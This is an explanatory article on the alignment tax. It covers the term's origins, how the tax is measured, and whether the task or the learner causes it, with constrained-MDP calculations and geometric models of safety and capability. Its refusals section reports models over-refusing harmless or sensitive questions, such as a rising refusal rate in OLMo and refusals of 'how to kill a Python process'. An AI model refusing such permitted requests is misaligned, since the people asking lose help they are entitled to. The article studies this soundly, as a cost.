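# Is the alignment tax set by the task or by the learner?

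## What the alignment tax is and what the question asks

The alignment tax is the performance that an AI system loses when its developers make it meet a safety requirement, compared with the same system without the requirement. Some researchers call this the "safety tax". A chatbot trained to refuse help with weapons may also solve fewer mathematics problems than before. A robot that must keep its distance from people may take longer to deliver a parcel. The loss varies a good deal between experiments, which raises the question of what causes it. The requirement may rule out the best behaviour, so that any system would lose some performance. Or a particular network, trained in a particular way, may have lost more than it had to.

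### Origin of the term and kinds of cost

The earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry comes from a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano described the tax as the cost "that I incur if I insist on alignment", and credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's earlier version, *aligning adds time* (2017), concerned time. It compares a careful project with one that cuts every corner, when both have the same ideas and computing power. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, though the finished system might be just as capable.

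Jan Leike's post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (December 2022) separated these meanings. Leike, then at OpenAI, called a drop in the model's capabilities a performance tax. A development tax is the labour and money that alignment takes. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, added 5 to 20% to GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the wait between having a raw model and having an aligned one, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and about three by the time Leike wrote. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses a broader definition that counts both the difficulty of implementing a safety method and the capability lost by using it. The question of whether the task or the learner sets the tax applies to the performance tax, because researcher hours and calendar time depend heavily on how a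 company organizes its work.

Leike's definition is a subtraction. If the unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned one scores Z′, with Z′ lower than Z, there is a performance tax on that capability. Leike also proposed a conversion into computing costs: if the aligned model needs T% more computation while answering to climb back to Z, the tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one carries a 100% tax. (Leike's other example, four answers on a tenth of all tasks, comes to 30% by this rule, although the post gives 40%.)

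Most experiments report the tax as a plain difference in scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a suite of general tests and subtracts the score after safety training from the score before it. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) does the same for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. By this measure, a model has no tax if its reasoning score stays the same or rises.

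The size of the tax can depend on which model counts as "before". Sun and colleagues define it as a raw pretrained model, yet their experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, two models already trained to follow instructions. Measured against a raw model, which is much harder to use, the tax from the same safety training could look smaller. The word "tax" sometimes also refers to a different quantity that involves no earlier version of the model. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, use "safety tax" for how much more often models refuse sensitive survey questions than harmless ones (23.9% against 12.4% across the instruction-tuned models they tested).

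### Rewards, costs and frontiers

The terms for describing what a task imposes come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every situation, or state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. Each action earns a reward, and the total reward in an episode is the return. To represent safety, the designer adds a second number, the cost, which rises whenever the system does something unwanted, such as bumping into a person. The designer also sets a cost budget, d, the highest expected cost a policy may incur. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), where "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

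Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy π and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost. The best that any policy could do within the budget is

$$F(d) = \max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

The values of F(d) across all budgets form the task frontier. This is a Pareto frontier, a set of outcomes at which improving one quantity worsens the other. The maximum in F(d) covers every conceivable policy, including those that no existing network could learn.

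A real learner usually falls short of the best possible frontier. The best results it gets at each level of safety form the achieved frontier, and the distance between the two frontiers is the learner's gap. Wherever there is a gap, some other policy would earn more return at the same level of safety, even if no one knows how to find it.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and gains most of its knowledge and skill. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward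 model. Developers often train for harmlessness and helpfulness together at this stage, so it can be hard to tell how much capability the model has lost from the safety training alone.

Reward models are imperfect, and a language model can earn high scores from them with text that people would dislike. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a term that keeps the new model's outputs statistically close to those of the model it started from. With r for the reward model's score, $\pi_0$ for the starting model and β for the strength of the penalty, training maximizes

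$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right].$$

The KL term is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and grows as they diverge. A large β tends to protect old skills but leaves less room for new behaviour, so varying β traces out a tradeoff curve. This curve is not the same as the task frontier, because nothing in the task requires the new model to stay near the old one. The penalty is a precaution against faulty reward models and catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new.

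### Three parts of a measured tax

Suppose researchers test a system with no safety requirement, then test it again under a budget d. Write G(d) for the learner's gap at that budget, and ∞ for no budget at all. The learner's true performance is F(d) − G(d), so the drop between the two tests comes to

$$\text{measured tax} = [F(\infty) - F(d)] + [G(d) - G(\infty)] + \text{measurement error}.$$

The first bracket is the loss the task imposes, and the second is how much the learner's gap from a perfect policy widens once the requirement applies. In an invented example, a perfect policy scores 100 without the requirement and 95 with it. An actual learner scores 90 without it and 78 with it, but a faulty marking script lowers the second score to 75. The researchers therefore report a tax of 15 points. The task accounts for 5 of them, the learner for 7 (its gap grows from 10 to 17) and the script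 for 3.

Measurement error matters only when it differs between the two tests, since an error that lowers both versions' scores equally cancels out. In practice it often differs, and prompt format is one reason. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had an unusually clean comparison because their safety measure was only a prompt, so they could test the same model with and without it. The prompt was about 4,600 words of fictional conversations in which an assistant behaves well. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered accuracy slightly. Changing the test's formatting affected accuracy much more.

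Comparison is even harder when the two models have had different training, because a shared prompt can favor either one. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) first gave raw and instruction-tuned models identical sentence-completion prompts, then retested the 21 tuned models with questions in the format of their training, in case the shared prompt had put them at a disadvantage. A shared prompt can also favor the tuned model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the accuracy of the raw Gemma-2-9B model by 20 to 54 percentage points on small samples of 50 questions. Anyone who had tested it only without the examples would have credited instruction tuning with skill that the raw model already had. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) likewise shows that, in mathematics, the benefit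 of tuning depends strongly on model size and on whether the prompt contains examples.

The same problem occurs outside safety research. An earlier method for skipping or repeating some of a model's layers had seemed to improve mathematics scores. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reproduced the method and found that the gain under the original set-up came from fixing the output format.

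Refusals are harder to classify. The test suite *aiXamine* (2025) includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a Python process". If a knowledge test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, the score falls even though the model may have forgotten nothing. Zahraei and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-32B, through three successive training stages, during which its refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 35.7%. The answers it still gave matched human survey data slightly better by the end (up from 0.599 to 0.667 on a scale to 1), though it may have been refusing the harder questions. Counting refusals as ignorance is therefore a measurement error in a test of knowledge, but in a test of usefulness the loss is real, because a programmer asking about Python gets no answer. That loss comes from the learner, since a better one would recognize the question as harmless.

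### What counts as the learner

"Learner" here includes the network, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights), the data, the starting model, and how the developers write the constraint into training. For example, they might subtract a fixed penalty for each unit of cost, or use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, a penalty per unit of cost that rises when the policy exceeds its budget and falls when it is below. Two learners with the same network and budget can learn different policies because of that choice alone.

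Architecture in the narrow sense determines the policy class, the set of behaviours that a network can represent. A robot whose network has no memory cannot slow down for a pedestrian who has just stepped behind a van, however long it trains. But architecture is only one possible cause of the tax. Sun and colleagues attribute part of it to interference, in which safety updates disturb the weights that support older skills. They also list data curation, badly specified objectives, poorly calibrated refusals, optimizer settings and the sensitivity of benchmarks. All of these except benchmark sensitivity would count as the learner's doing if the developers could correct them without changing what they require of the system. The timing and content of the data may matter too. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that mixing synthetic documents into the pretraining data, with no new algorithm or architecture,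 had only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

The requirement itself, though, belongs to the task. "Never discuss killing" and "never help anyone commit violence" are different requirements with different task frontiers. Every possible system fails the programmer with the Python question under the first requirement, but no system has to under the second. Anyone who calls a tax unavoidable therefore has to say exactly which requirement they mean. A developer who swaps one for the other has changed the task without improving the learner.

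### Negative taxes

Safety training sometimes raises performance, which Leike calls a negative performance tax. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds a broader argument on such results and on the wide adoption of RLHF. One commenter objected that the tax can't fall below zero, because the model would have been at least as capable if raters had rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm.

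The two sides are mostly talking about different brackets. The task's part cannot be negative, because every policy that respects the budget was also available without it. The learner's part can be negative, because the unconstrained system was probably far from its own frontier, and training meant to make it safe may also move it closer. The commenter is comparing the safe model with the best unsafe one that the same effort could have produced, while a before-and-after experiment compares it with the model that happened to exist beforehand. A negative result in such an experiment is good news for the developer, but it does not show that the task's part is zero.

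### Why the division matters

Leike worried that because customers can easily switch between rival models, even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company whose competitors did not have one. He thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be tolerable for AI systems that do alignment research and don't compete for customers. If most of the tax comes from the learner, better engineering can remove it, which eases the pressure to skip safety work. If it comes from the task, managers and regulators, rather than engineers, have to decide whether to accept the tax or change the requirement.

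A developer who mistakes a loss caused by the learner for one set by the task will give up safety that was available without losing performance. A developer who makes the opposite mistake may spend years looking for an optimizer that cannot exist. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. That seems the right default, though it leaves open how much of any given loss would remain with a better learner.

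Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the tax. In small problems, a computer can find the best policy exactly, so researchers can calculate the task's part directly. In constrained reinforcement learning, they can hold the task fixed and change the network or the form of the constraint. Any loss that disappears at the same level of safety was due to the learner. Nobody can compute the task frontier for a language model. An experiment that removes part of a loss shows that this part was avoidable, but the rest might be due to the task or to a learner that no one has improved yet. Models being compared usually differ in several ways at once, so comparisons between them suggest causes more than they establish them. Deployed systems show what users actually lose, but that loss combines the effects of refusals, company policy and the quirks of the tests.

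## Computing the tradeoff a task imposes

When a task is small and researchers know all of its rules, a computer can calculate the task frontier exactly. The rules of a CMDP consist of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the probability μ(s) that an episode starts in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes rewards and costs count for less the later they come. If r(s,a) is the reward for an action and c(s,a) its cost, the expected return and cost in the definition of F(d) are

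$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

### Counting visits

Searching over policies directly is awkward, because each action changes which states come later. The standard approach is to search over visit counts instead. Let ρ(s,a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, giving less weight to later visits. The return is then the sum of ρ(s,a)r(s,a) over all states and actions, and the cost is the sum of ρ(s,a)c(s,a). The counts must also be consistent with each other. Visits to a state have to equal the episodes that start there plus the arrivals from other steps:

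$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s\,|\,s',a')\,\rho(s',a'), \qquad \rho \ge 0.$$

Everything here is linear in ρ, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve to optimality. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs is the usual reference for the method. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, gives a short proof of the key step, that for any policy, even one that uses its whole history, some policy without memory produces the same visit counts. The program's solution is therefore optimal among all policies. Dividing ρ(s,a) by the total visits to s turns the solution back into a policy. Every linear program also has a dual, with one variable for each constraint. In the dual given in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the variable for the cost constraint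 is the Lagrange multiplier λ.

The tax depends on where episodes begin, because μ(s) appears in the equations. In an example from Szepesvári's post, a system starts on the left or on the right, and only the first step counts. On the right, it gains one point each of reward and safety. On the left, it can stay and gain nothing, or move, which gains a point of reward and loses a point of safety. The average safety score must not fall below zero. If half the episodes start on the left, the system can always move, and there is no tax. If three quarters start there, the best policy moves from the left only one time in three, and its return drops from 1 to 0.5. A tax measured on one mix of situations may therefore not carry over to another, even for a perfect policy.

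### Two routes and a budget

A delivery robot can take one of two routes. The fast one earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 1, the slow one earns 6 at no cost, and the budget for expected cost is 0.25. Each episode has a single decision, so the visit counts are the probabilities of the two routes. A robot that takes the fast route with probability p has an expected return of 6 + 4p and an expected cost of p. Its highest expected return within the budget is 7, at p = 0.25. It would earn 10 without the budget, so the task imposes a tax of 3. A robot that cannot randomize must always take the slow route, which earns 6. Its tax is 4, of which 1 comes from the learner.

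The same calculation for other budgets gives F(d) = 6 + 4d up to d = 1, after which the frontier is flat at 10. This curve is concave, meaning that it never dips below a straight line between two of its points. The same holds for every CMDP whose policies may randomize, because we can toss a fair coin at the start of each episode to choose between the best policies for two budgets. The expected return and expected cost are then both halfway between those of the two policies, so the frontier at the middle budget must be at least as high as the average of the two returns. Each further cut in the budget therefore loses at least as much return as the last cut of the same size.

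Experimenters can use concavity as a check. If a learner's result at one budget falls below the straight line between its results at two others, choosing between those two systems at random would do better, so the dip must be part of the learner's gap or measurement noise.

### The multiplier as a slope

A learner that trains with a penalty maximizes reward minus λ times cost. The fast route is then worth 10 − λ and the slow route 6, so they tie at λ = 4. This is also the slope of the frontier. In general, wherever the frontier has no corner, the optimal multiplier is the rate at which the best return rises as the budget loosens:

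$$\lambda^*(d) = F'(d), \qquad F(\infty) - F(d) = \int_d^{\infty} \lambda^*(u)\,du.$$

In the example, the integral is 4 × 0.75 = 3, which is the tax found above. A large multiplier at the end of training does not necessarily mean a large tax, because the frontier may be steep only near the chosen budget.

If some policy meets the constraint with a margin ξ, the optimal multiplier λ is at most the return that this policy gives up, divided by ξ. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use this bound in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. The slow route has a margin of 0.25 and earns 1 point less than the best mixture, so λ can be at most 1/0.25 = 4, which is its value here.

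A learner that always takes the higher-scoring route keeps switching routes around the tie at λ = 4. Below 4 it takes the fast route and exceeds the budget, so λ rises. Above 4 it takes the slow route, and λ falls again. Since the fast route overshoots the budget by 0.75 and the slow route undershoots it by 0.25, the learner takes the fast route about a quarter of the time. That is the correct average over training, although none of the individual policies along the way is correct.

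### Adding a detour

Adding a detour with a reward of 9 and a cost of 0.25 lowers the tax from 3 to 1, because the detour fits the budget exactly and earns more reward than the mixture. The frontier now has a corner at the detour, with a slope of 12 on one side and 4/3 on the other, and any multiplier λ between them makes the detour the best choice. The learner no longer has to randomize or find one exact value of λ.

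A learner that never tries the detour behaves as though only the two original routes existed. If it can randomize, its measured tax is 3, of which 2 points are its own gap, and its multiplier hovers around 4. At that value the detour would score 9 − 1 = 8, against 6 for either of the other routes, so the learner misses the detour because it lacks experience of it, not because of the penalty. Nothing in the learner's own results would reveal the mistake.

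If the detour's reward is only 6.5, penalties fail in a different way. A robot that can randomize ignores this detour, because mixing the other two routes earns 7 at the same cost. For a robot that cannot, the detour is the best choice within the budget, half a point better than the slow route. Yet no multiplier ever selects it. To beat the slow route, the detour needs

$$6.5 - 0.25\lambda > 6, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda < 2.$$

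To beat the fast route, it needs

$$6.5 - 0.25\lambda > 10 - \lambda, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda > 4\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

A developer could try every possible penalty and conclude that a robot without randomization must incur a tax of at least 4, even though one available route has a tax of 3.5. Listing the routes that fit the budget and picking the best one would have found it. The extra half point comes from how the developer wrote the constraint into training.

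### How much randomness the optimum needs

Exact solutions need very little randomness. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, studied systems with finitely many states and a single limit on long-run average cost. Under mild conditions, the best policy is either deterministic or a biased coin toss between two deterministic policies, both optimal at the same λ. In a note added in proof, they reported that the policy needs to randomize in at most one state. The robot with two routes is therefore a fairly representative example.

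Ruling out randomness makes the problem much harder to solve. Szepesvári's post shows that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method handles every large case in a reasonable time. The proof uses the problem of finding a round trip that visits each of N places exactly once. The system gets a point whenever it leaves home, and the constraint requires the total it would collect by leaving home every N steps. A deterministic policy can meet that requirement only by making such a round trip.

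Still, operators sometimes have good reasons to forbid randomness. Szepesvári mentions accountability and explainability, with websites and self-driving cars as examples. In one delivery out of four, the robot's best mixture takes the route that exceeds the budget of 0.25, while an operator may want every delivery to stay within it. The ban on mixing is then part of the requirement, and with only the two original routes the task itself imposes a tax of 4. The linear program above does not describe that task, because its budget applies to the average.

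### Zero duality gap

Penalties can also provide an estimate of the frontier's height. For each λ, let a perfect optimizer maximize the return minus λ times any overspending:

$$D(\lambda) = \max_{\pi}\, \big[J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big].$$

For a policy within its budget, the second term is zero or positive, so D(λ) is never lower than F(d). The duality gap is the amount by which the lowest value of D exceeds F(d). With the two original routes, D(λ) = max(10 − λ, 6) + 0.25λ. This is 10 at λ = 0 and 8 at λ = 8, with a minimum of 7 at λ = 4. The minimum equals F(d), so the gap is zero. If the robot cannot randomize and has the 6.5-point detour, the minimum is still 7 but the best feasible return is 6.5, so the gap is 0.5 points.

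Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero for discounted CMDPs in general. They assume bounded rewards and costs, policies that may use any probability distribution over actions, and at least one policy that meets every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The return is not a concave function of the policy, so their proof uses visit counts instead. A mixture of two achievable sets of counts is also achievable, which makes the frontier concave. Together with Slater's condition, this concavity makes the gap zero.

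The duality gap can be positive when the assumptions fail. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which a transition probability could lie anywhere between two values and the policy has to allow for the worst case. The gap in this example is positive, and it disappears when the two values coincide. However, randomization is not always necessary. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves a zero gap for deterministic policies in continuous tasks, provided that, roughly, no single exact state has a positive probability. The policy can then use small variations in the state instead of randomizing. For instance, a robot could take the fast route only when the wind speed is in its top quarter.

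A zero gap guarantees that penalties can find the height of the frontier, but they may still fail to find a policy that reaches it. At λ = 4, the fast route, the slow route and every mixture of the two score the same, but only one mixture solves the constrained problem. Ding and colleagues use "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that one can insert the optimal multiplier and then solve an ordinary single-reward problem.

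Two years after the zero-gap proof, the same four researchers published *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). It describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place between them. Tossing a fair coin at every step is an optimal policy. Fixed weights on time spent in each region cannot replace the two requirements, because no choice of weights singles out this policy, even though the duality gap is zero. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle, which is too much. If the larger weight is above 1, it stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, all policies score the same. Fixed weights can therefore create a tax that the task does not require, even when the optimizer works perfectly.

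### Networks that cannot represent the best policy

The zero-gap theorem allows every possible policy, whereas a network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues also bounded the loss from this restriction. Suppose that for any policy the network can produce a copy whose action probabilities, in every state, differ from the original's by at most ε in total. Let $B_0$ be the largest possible reward per step and B the largest possible cost. Then the optimum that penalties find with the network falls short of the true one by at most

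$$(B_0 + \lambda_\varepsilon B)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. The first term covers the reward lost through imperfect copying. The second arises because an imperfect copy may overspend, so the policy it copies must leave some budget unused, and λ is the price of doing so. A coarse network therefore does more damage where the frontier is steep. (The formula fits returns expressed as a per-step average. For raw discounted totals, the paper's own lemma on accumulated error implies a second factor of 1/(1 − γ).)

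The paper's heading for this result is "(almost) no price to pay", which is true in the limit of very expressive networks. For a particular network, the bound can be too loose to help. With rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, λ = 4 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 500ε, so guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 would require ε below 0.0002. Paternain and colleagues also acknowledge that most networks in this field output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot copy arbitrary policies. For example, a network that outputs one average steering angle cannot take the left bridge on some journeys and the right bridge on others.

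Their experiment also has two bridges. An agent on a grid earns 10 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. The shortest path crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When the researchers solved each penalized problem exactly, with a shortest-path algorithm, the duality gap practically vanished. When they instead took one approximate learning step at a time, the gap shrank more slowly. They then made the policy coarser by forcing the agent to act the same way throughout each group of neighbouring squares. The gap grew, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy. Since the grid, the rewards and the constraint stayed the same, this extra loss came entirely from the policy class.

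Limited memory has a similar effect. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) studies systems that cannot see the full state and act on only a limited part of their history. If the designer knows how far off the cost estimated from this shortened history can be, they can stay safe by tightening the budget by that amount. The resulting loss of return depends on the multiplier, and the paper's bound on this loss shrinks to zero as the history gets longer.

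### Convergence of the final policy

For years, most guarantees for methods that update the policy and λ together covered only a mixture of all the policies produced during training. To deploy the mixture, a developer would have to store every policy and pick one at random, which might badly violate the constraint. Ding and colleagues gave what they believed to be the first guarantee, with an explicit rate, that the final policy approaches the optimum when both updates run at the same speed.

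One of their two methods adds a bonus for randomness, which removes the tie. If the bonus has strength τ, the robot's best response to λ is to take the fast route with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda - 4)/\tau}}.$$

This changes smoothly with λ instead of jumping from 1 to 0, and it equals 0.25 at about λ = 4 + 1.1τ. A single policy now solves the problem, and training can converge to it.

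Many earlier guarantees for final policies assumed that an episode might start in any state. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its fastest method that does so, the number of policy updates grows roughly as the error to the power −3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. An earlier method that avoided the assumption, for episodes of fixed length, had an exponent of −10, so halving the error took about a thousand times as many. On a test problem with two actions, an older method kept oscillating while one of Lu and colleagues' methods converged to the optimum with no constraint violation. Their proofs cover policies that store a separate probability for each state and action, and a simple kind of function approximation, but not deep networks. In the small problems covered by the proofs, a final policy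 that stays far from the frontier reflects the choice of algorithm or too little training.

### What the calculations leave out

The linear program needs the transition probabilities in advance. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) states this condition, then considers learners that don't know the probabilities. Such a learner has to gather data by acting, and the actions that would reveal a good detour may themselves carry a penalty. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) treats this difficulty as a separate problem. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) studies how much data a learner needs, but allows it to query a simulator at any state and action. With that access, the learner cannot overlook the detour as a real robot could.

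Estimation noise affects the measured tax even when the policy is perfect. Suppose researchers run the robot's mixture for 100 deliveries and count how often it takes the costly road. The standard error of the average cost is about 0.04. At a slope of 4, an error of that size shifts the measured tax by about 0.17 points, so small differences in tax between two learners can easily be due to chance.

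The size of the task is the hardest limit to get around. The program has one unknown for every pair of state and action, so a grid of 100 squares with four moves has 400 unknowns. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible states after 100 tokens of text. The frontier is still concave in a task of that size, so researchers can look for dips between models, but they cannot compute how high the frontier is.

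## Theories of the tax inside language models

Because nobody can list the states of a language model, some theorists look for the tradeoff inside the network instead. Each layer of the model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation. We can picture this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. For example, moving the point along one of these directions can make a chatbot refuse a harmless request. If safety is one direction and mathematical skill is another, the angle between them might determine how much skill the model loses as it becomes safer.

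In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) turned this picture into a set of formulas. The paper reports no new experiments, so the case for the formulas depends on their assumptions and on tests by others.

### Angles and a budget for change

Let v be the direction, of length 1, in which the representation becomes safer. For a capability such as arithmetic, Young takes a numerical score and finds the direction c, also of length 1, in which a small shift raises the score fastest. Safety training shifts the representation by δ. To a first approximation, safety and capability change by

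$$\Delta_S = v \cdot \delta, \qquad \Delta_C = c \cdot \delta.$$

The shift cannot be longer than a budget B, which represents the KL penalty. Suppose the developer wants capability to change by exactly ΔC. That takes a shift of length ΔC along c and leaves a length of √(B² − ΔC²) to spend at right angles to c. If α is the angle between v and c, the safety direction has a component cos α along c and sin α at right angles to it. The largest possible safety gain is therefore

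$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}.$$

With several capabilities, their directions span a flat subspace. Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the shadow that v casts on this subspace, which for a single capability is cos² α. Setting every capability change to zero gives the "tax-free" safety gain:

$$\Delta_S^{\text{free}} = B\sqrt{1-\tau}.$$

Young points out that the joint tax rate for several tasks can be lower than the sum of their separate rates, because capabilities overlap. It can also be far higher. If the directions for arithmetic and algebra are 10° apart, and safety lies in the same plane at a right angle to arithmetic, the separate tax rates are 0 for arithmetic and 0.03 for algebra, but the joint rate is 1, because holding both skills exactly fixed prevents any movement in that plane.

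### The missing sign

Squaring the cosine discards its sign, and with it the difference between a capability that safety training harms and one that it improves. The formulas give these results for five angles:

| Angle α | Tax rate τ | Safety gain, capability fixed | Safety gain, capability may rise but not fall | Capability change when pushing only for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | B | +B |
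| 60° | 0.25 | 0.866B | B | +0.5B |
| 90° | 0 | B | B | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.866B | 0.866B | −0.5B |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | 0 | −B |

The tax rate τ and the tax-free gain are the same at 60° and 120°, but pushing only for safety raises capability at 60° and lowers it at 120°. A developer who knew only τ could not tell whether making a model safer would reduce its capability. Young describes angles near zero as the "entangled regime", in which each gain in safety reduces capability by almost as much. By the paper's own definitions, however, safety and capability rise together at 0°, and the one-for-one loss occurs at 180°.

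The mix-up may arise because the paper introduces v as a measure of "safety-relevant content". A direction that represents dangerous chemistry could well lie close to the direction for chemistry in general. But moving a model along the dangerous-chemistry direction makes it more dangerous, so safety increases in the opposite direction, which would be at nearly 180° to the one for chemistry.

The tax-free gain also counts an improvement in capability as a violation, though most developers would be happy for arithmetic to get better. If they require only that it not get worse, there is no tax at any angle up to 90°. In the example with arithmetic and algebra, this looser requirement raises the tax-free gain from zero to at least 0.98B.

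Even when the sign is known, τ is an awkward predictor of how much performance on a task will drop, which is one of the uses Young proposes for it. Pushing only for safety changes a capability by B cos α, which has size B√τ, so performance on a task with a tax rate of 0.25 changes five times as much as on one with a rate of 0.01, not 25 times. Using cos α instead would predict both the size and the direction of the change.

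In one sense, safety still reduces the capability gain at 60°, since a developer who used the whole budget on capability would gain B instead of 0.5B. The LessWrong commenter had this comparison in mind when arguing that taxes can't be negative. But the loss here comes from the KL penalty, not from the task.

Another of Young's results, about conflicts between two safety goals such as harmlessness and helpfulness, does take signs into account. It covers a capability that advances one goal and sets back the other. According to the theorem, holding that capability fixed always makes the goals more compatible. If the goals start out unrelated and have cosines of 0.6 and −0.6 to the capability, the cosine between them does rise, from 0 to 0.56. But the theorem fails for some goals that already conflict. If the cosine between the goals starts at −0.5, and their cosines to the capability are 0.9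 and −0.1, the paper's formula gives a new cosine of about −0.95, so the conflict gets worse.

### Crowding and the width of the model

Young then asks how the tax rate depends on d, which here means the number of dimensions in the representation (the model's width), not a cost budget. Networks seem to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, so even unrelated concepts have to overlap a little. The tax rate splits into an irreducible part, τ₀, which would remain in an infinitely wide model, and a part due to crowding. Two random directions in d dimensions have a squared cosine of 1/d on average. If m′ capabilities have no real connection with safety, then

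$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d}.$$

The rate has some independent support. This kind of crowding is called *superposition*, and *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that typical overlaps shrink as one over the square root of the width d, so their squares shrink as 1/d. However, that work examined prediction error and not safety.

Crowding is small for plausible numbers. A model with about 7 billion parameters often has a width of 4,096. A hundred unrelated capabilities would then add 0.024 to the tax rate and reduce the tax-free safety gain by about 1.2%. Doubling the width would halve both effects. Crowding matters much more if wider models also acquire proportionally more capabilities. With one unrelated capability for every four dimensions, crowding adds 0.25 to the tax rate at any width. Young shows that crowding disappears with scale only if the number of capabilities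 grows more slowly than the width. There is no agreed way to count a model's capabilities, so it is hard to say which case applies.

Random overlaps are also as likely to be positive as negative, so crowding should slightly improve performance on some unrelated tasks and slightly reduce it on others, with no average loss to first order.

Young uses the split to derive a test that an AI company could run. The company would plot each task's tax rate against model width in a family of models. If the rate keeps falling, the tax is an engineering problem that scale will solve, but if it levels off above zero, the tradeoff is fundamental. The rate might level off for persuasive writing, because persuasive and manipulative writing both require a model of what the reader believes and finds moving.

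The test has the same sign problem, because a rate that levels off might belong to a capability that safety training improves. It would also be very noisy for individual tasks. If directions were random at each width, doubling the width would raise an unrelated task's tax rate about 39% of the time, even though it would halve the average rate. A convincing result would need many tasks and several widths.

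A bigger difficulty is that τ₀ depends on how concepts occur together in the training data and on which representation suits that data best. Developers can change the data without changing what they require of the system, so a tax rate that levels off shows only that widening the network won't help, and other changes to the learner still might.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The formulas describe small changes to one layer of an existing model. The angle is therefore a property of that network, and another network trained for the same task could have a different angle. The budget B comes from the training recipe. Only τ₀ might reflect the task, subject to the reservation about data above.

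The angle can also depend on the penalty. The basic formulas penalize shifts equally in every direction, but Young gives a correction for budgets that restrict some directions more than others. If a change along one axis uses four times as much KL as an equal change along another, two directions at a right angle can behave as if they were 53° apart.

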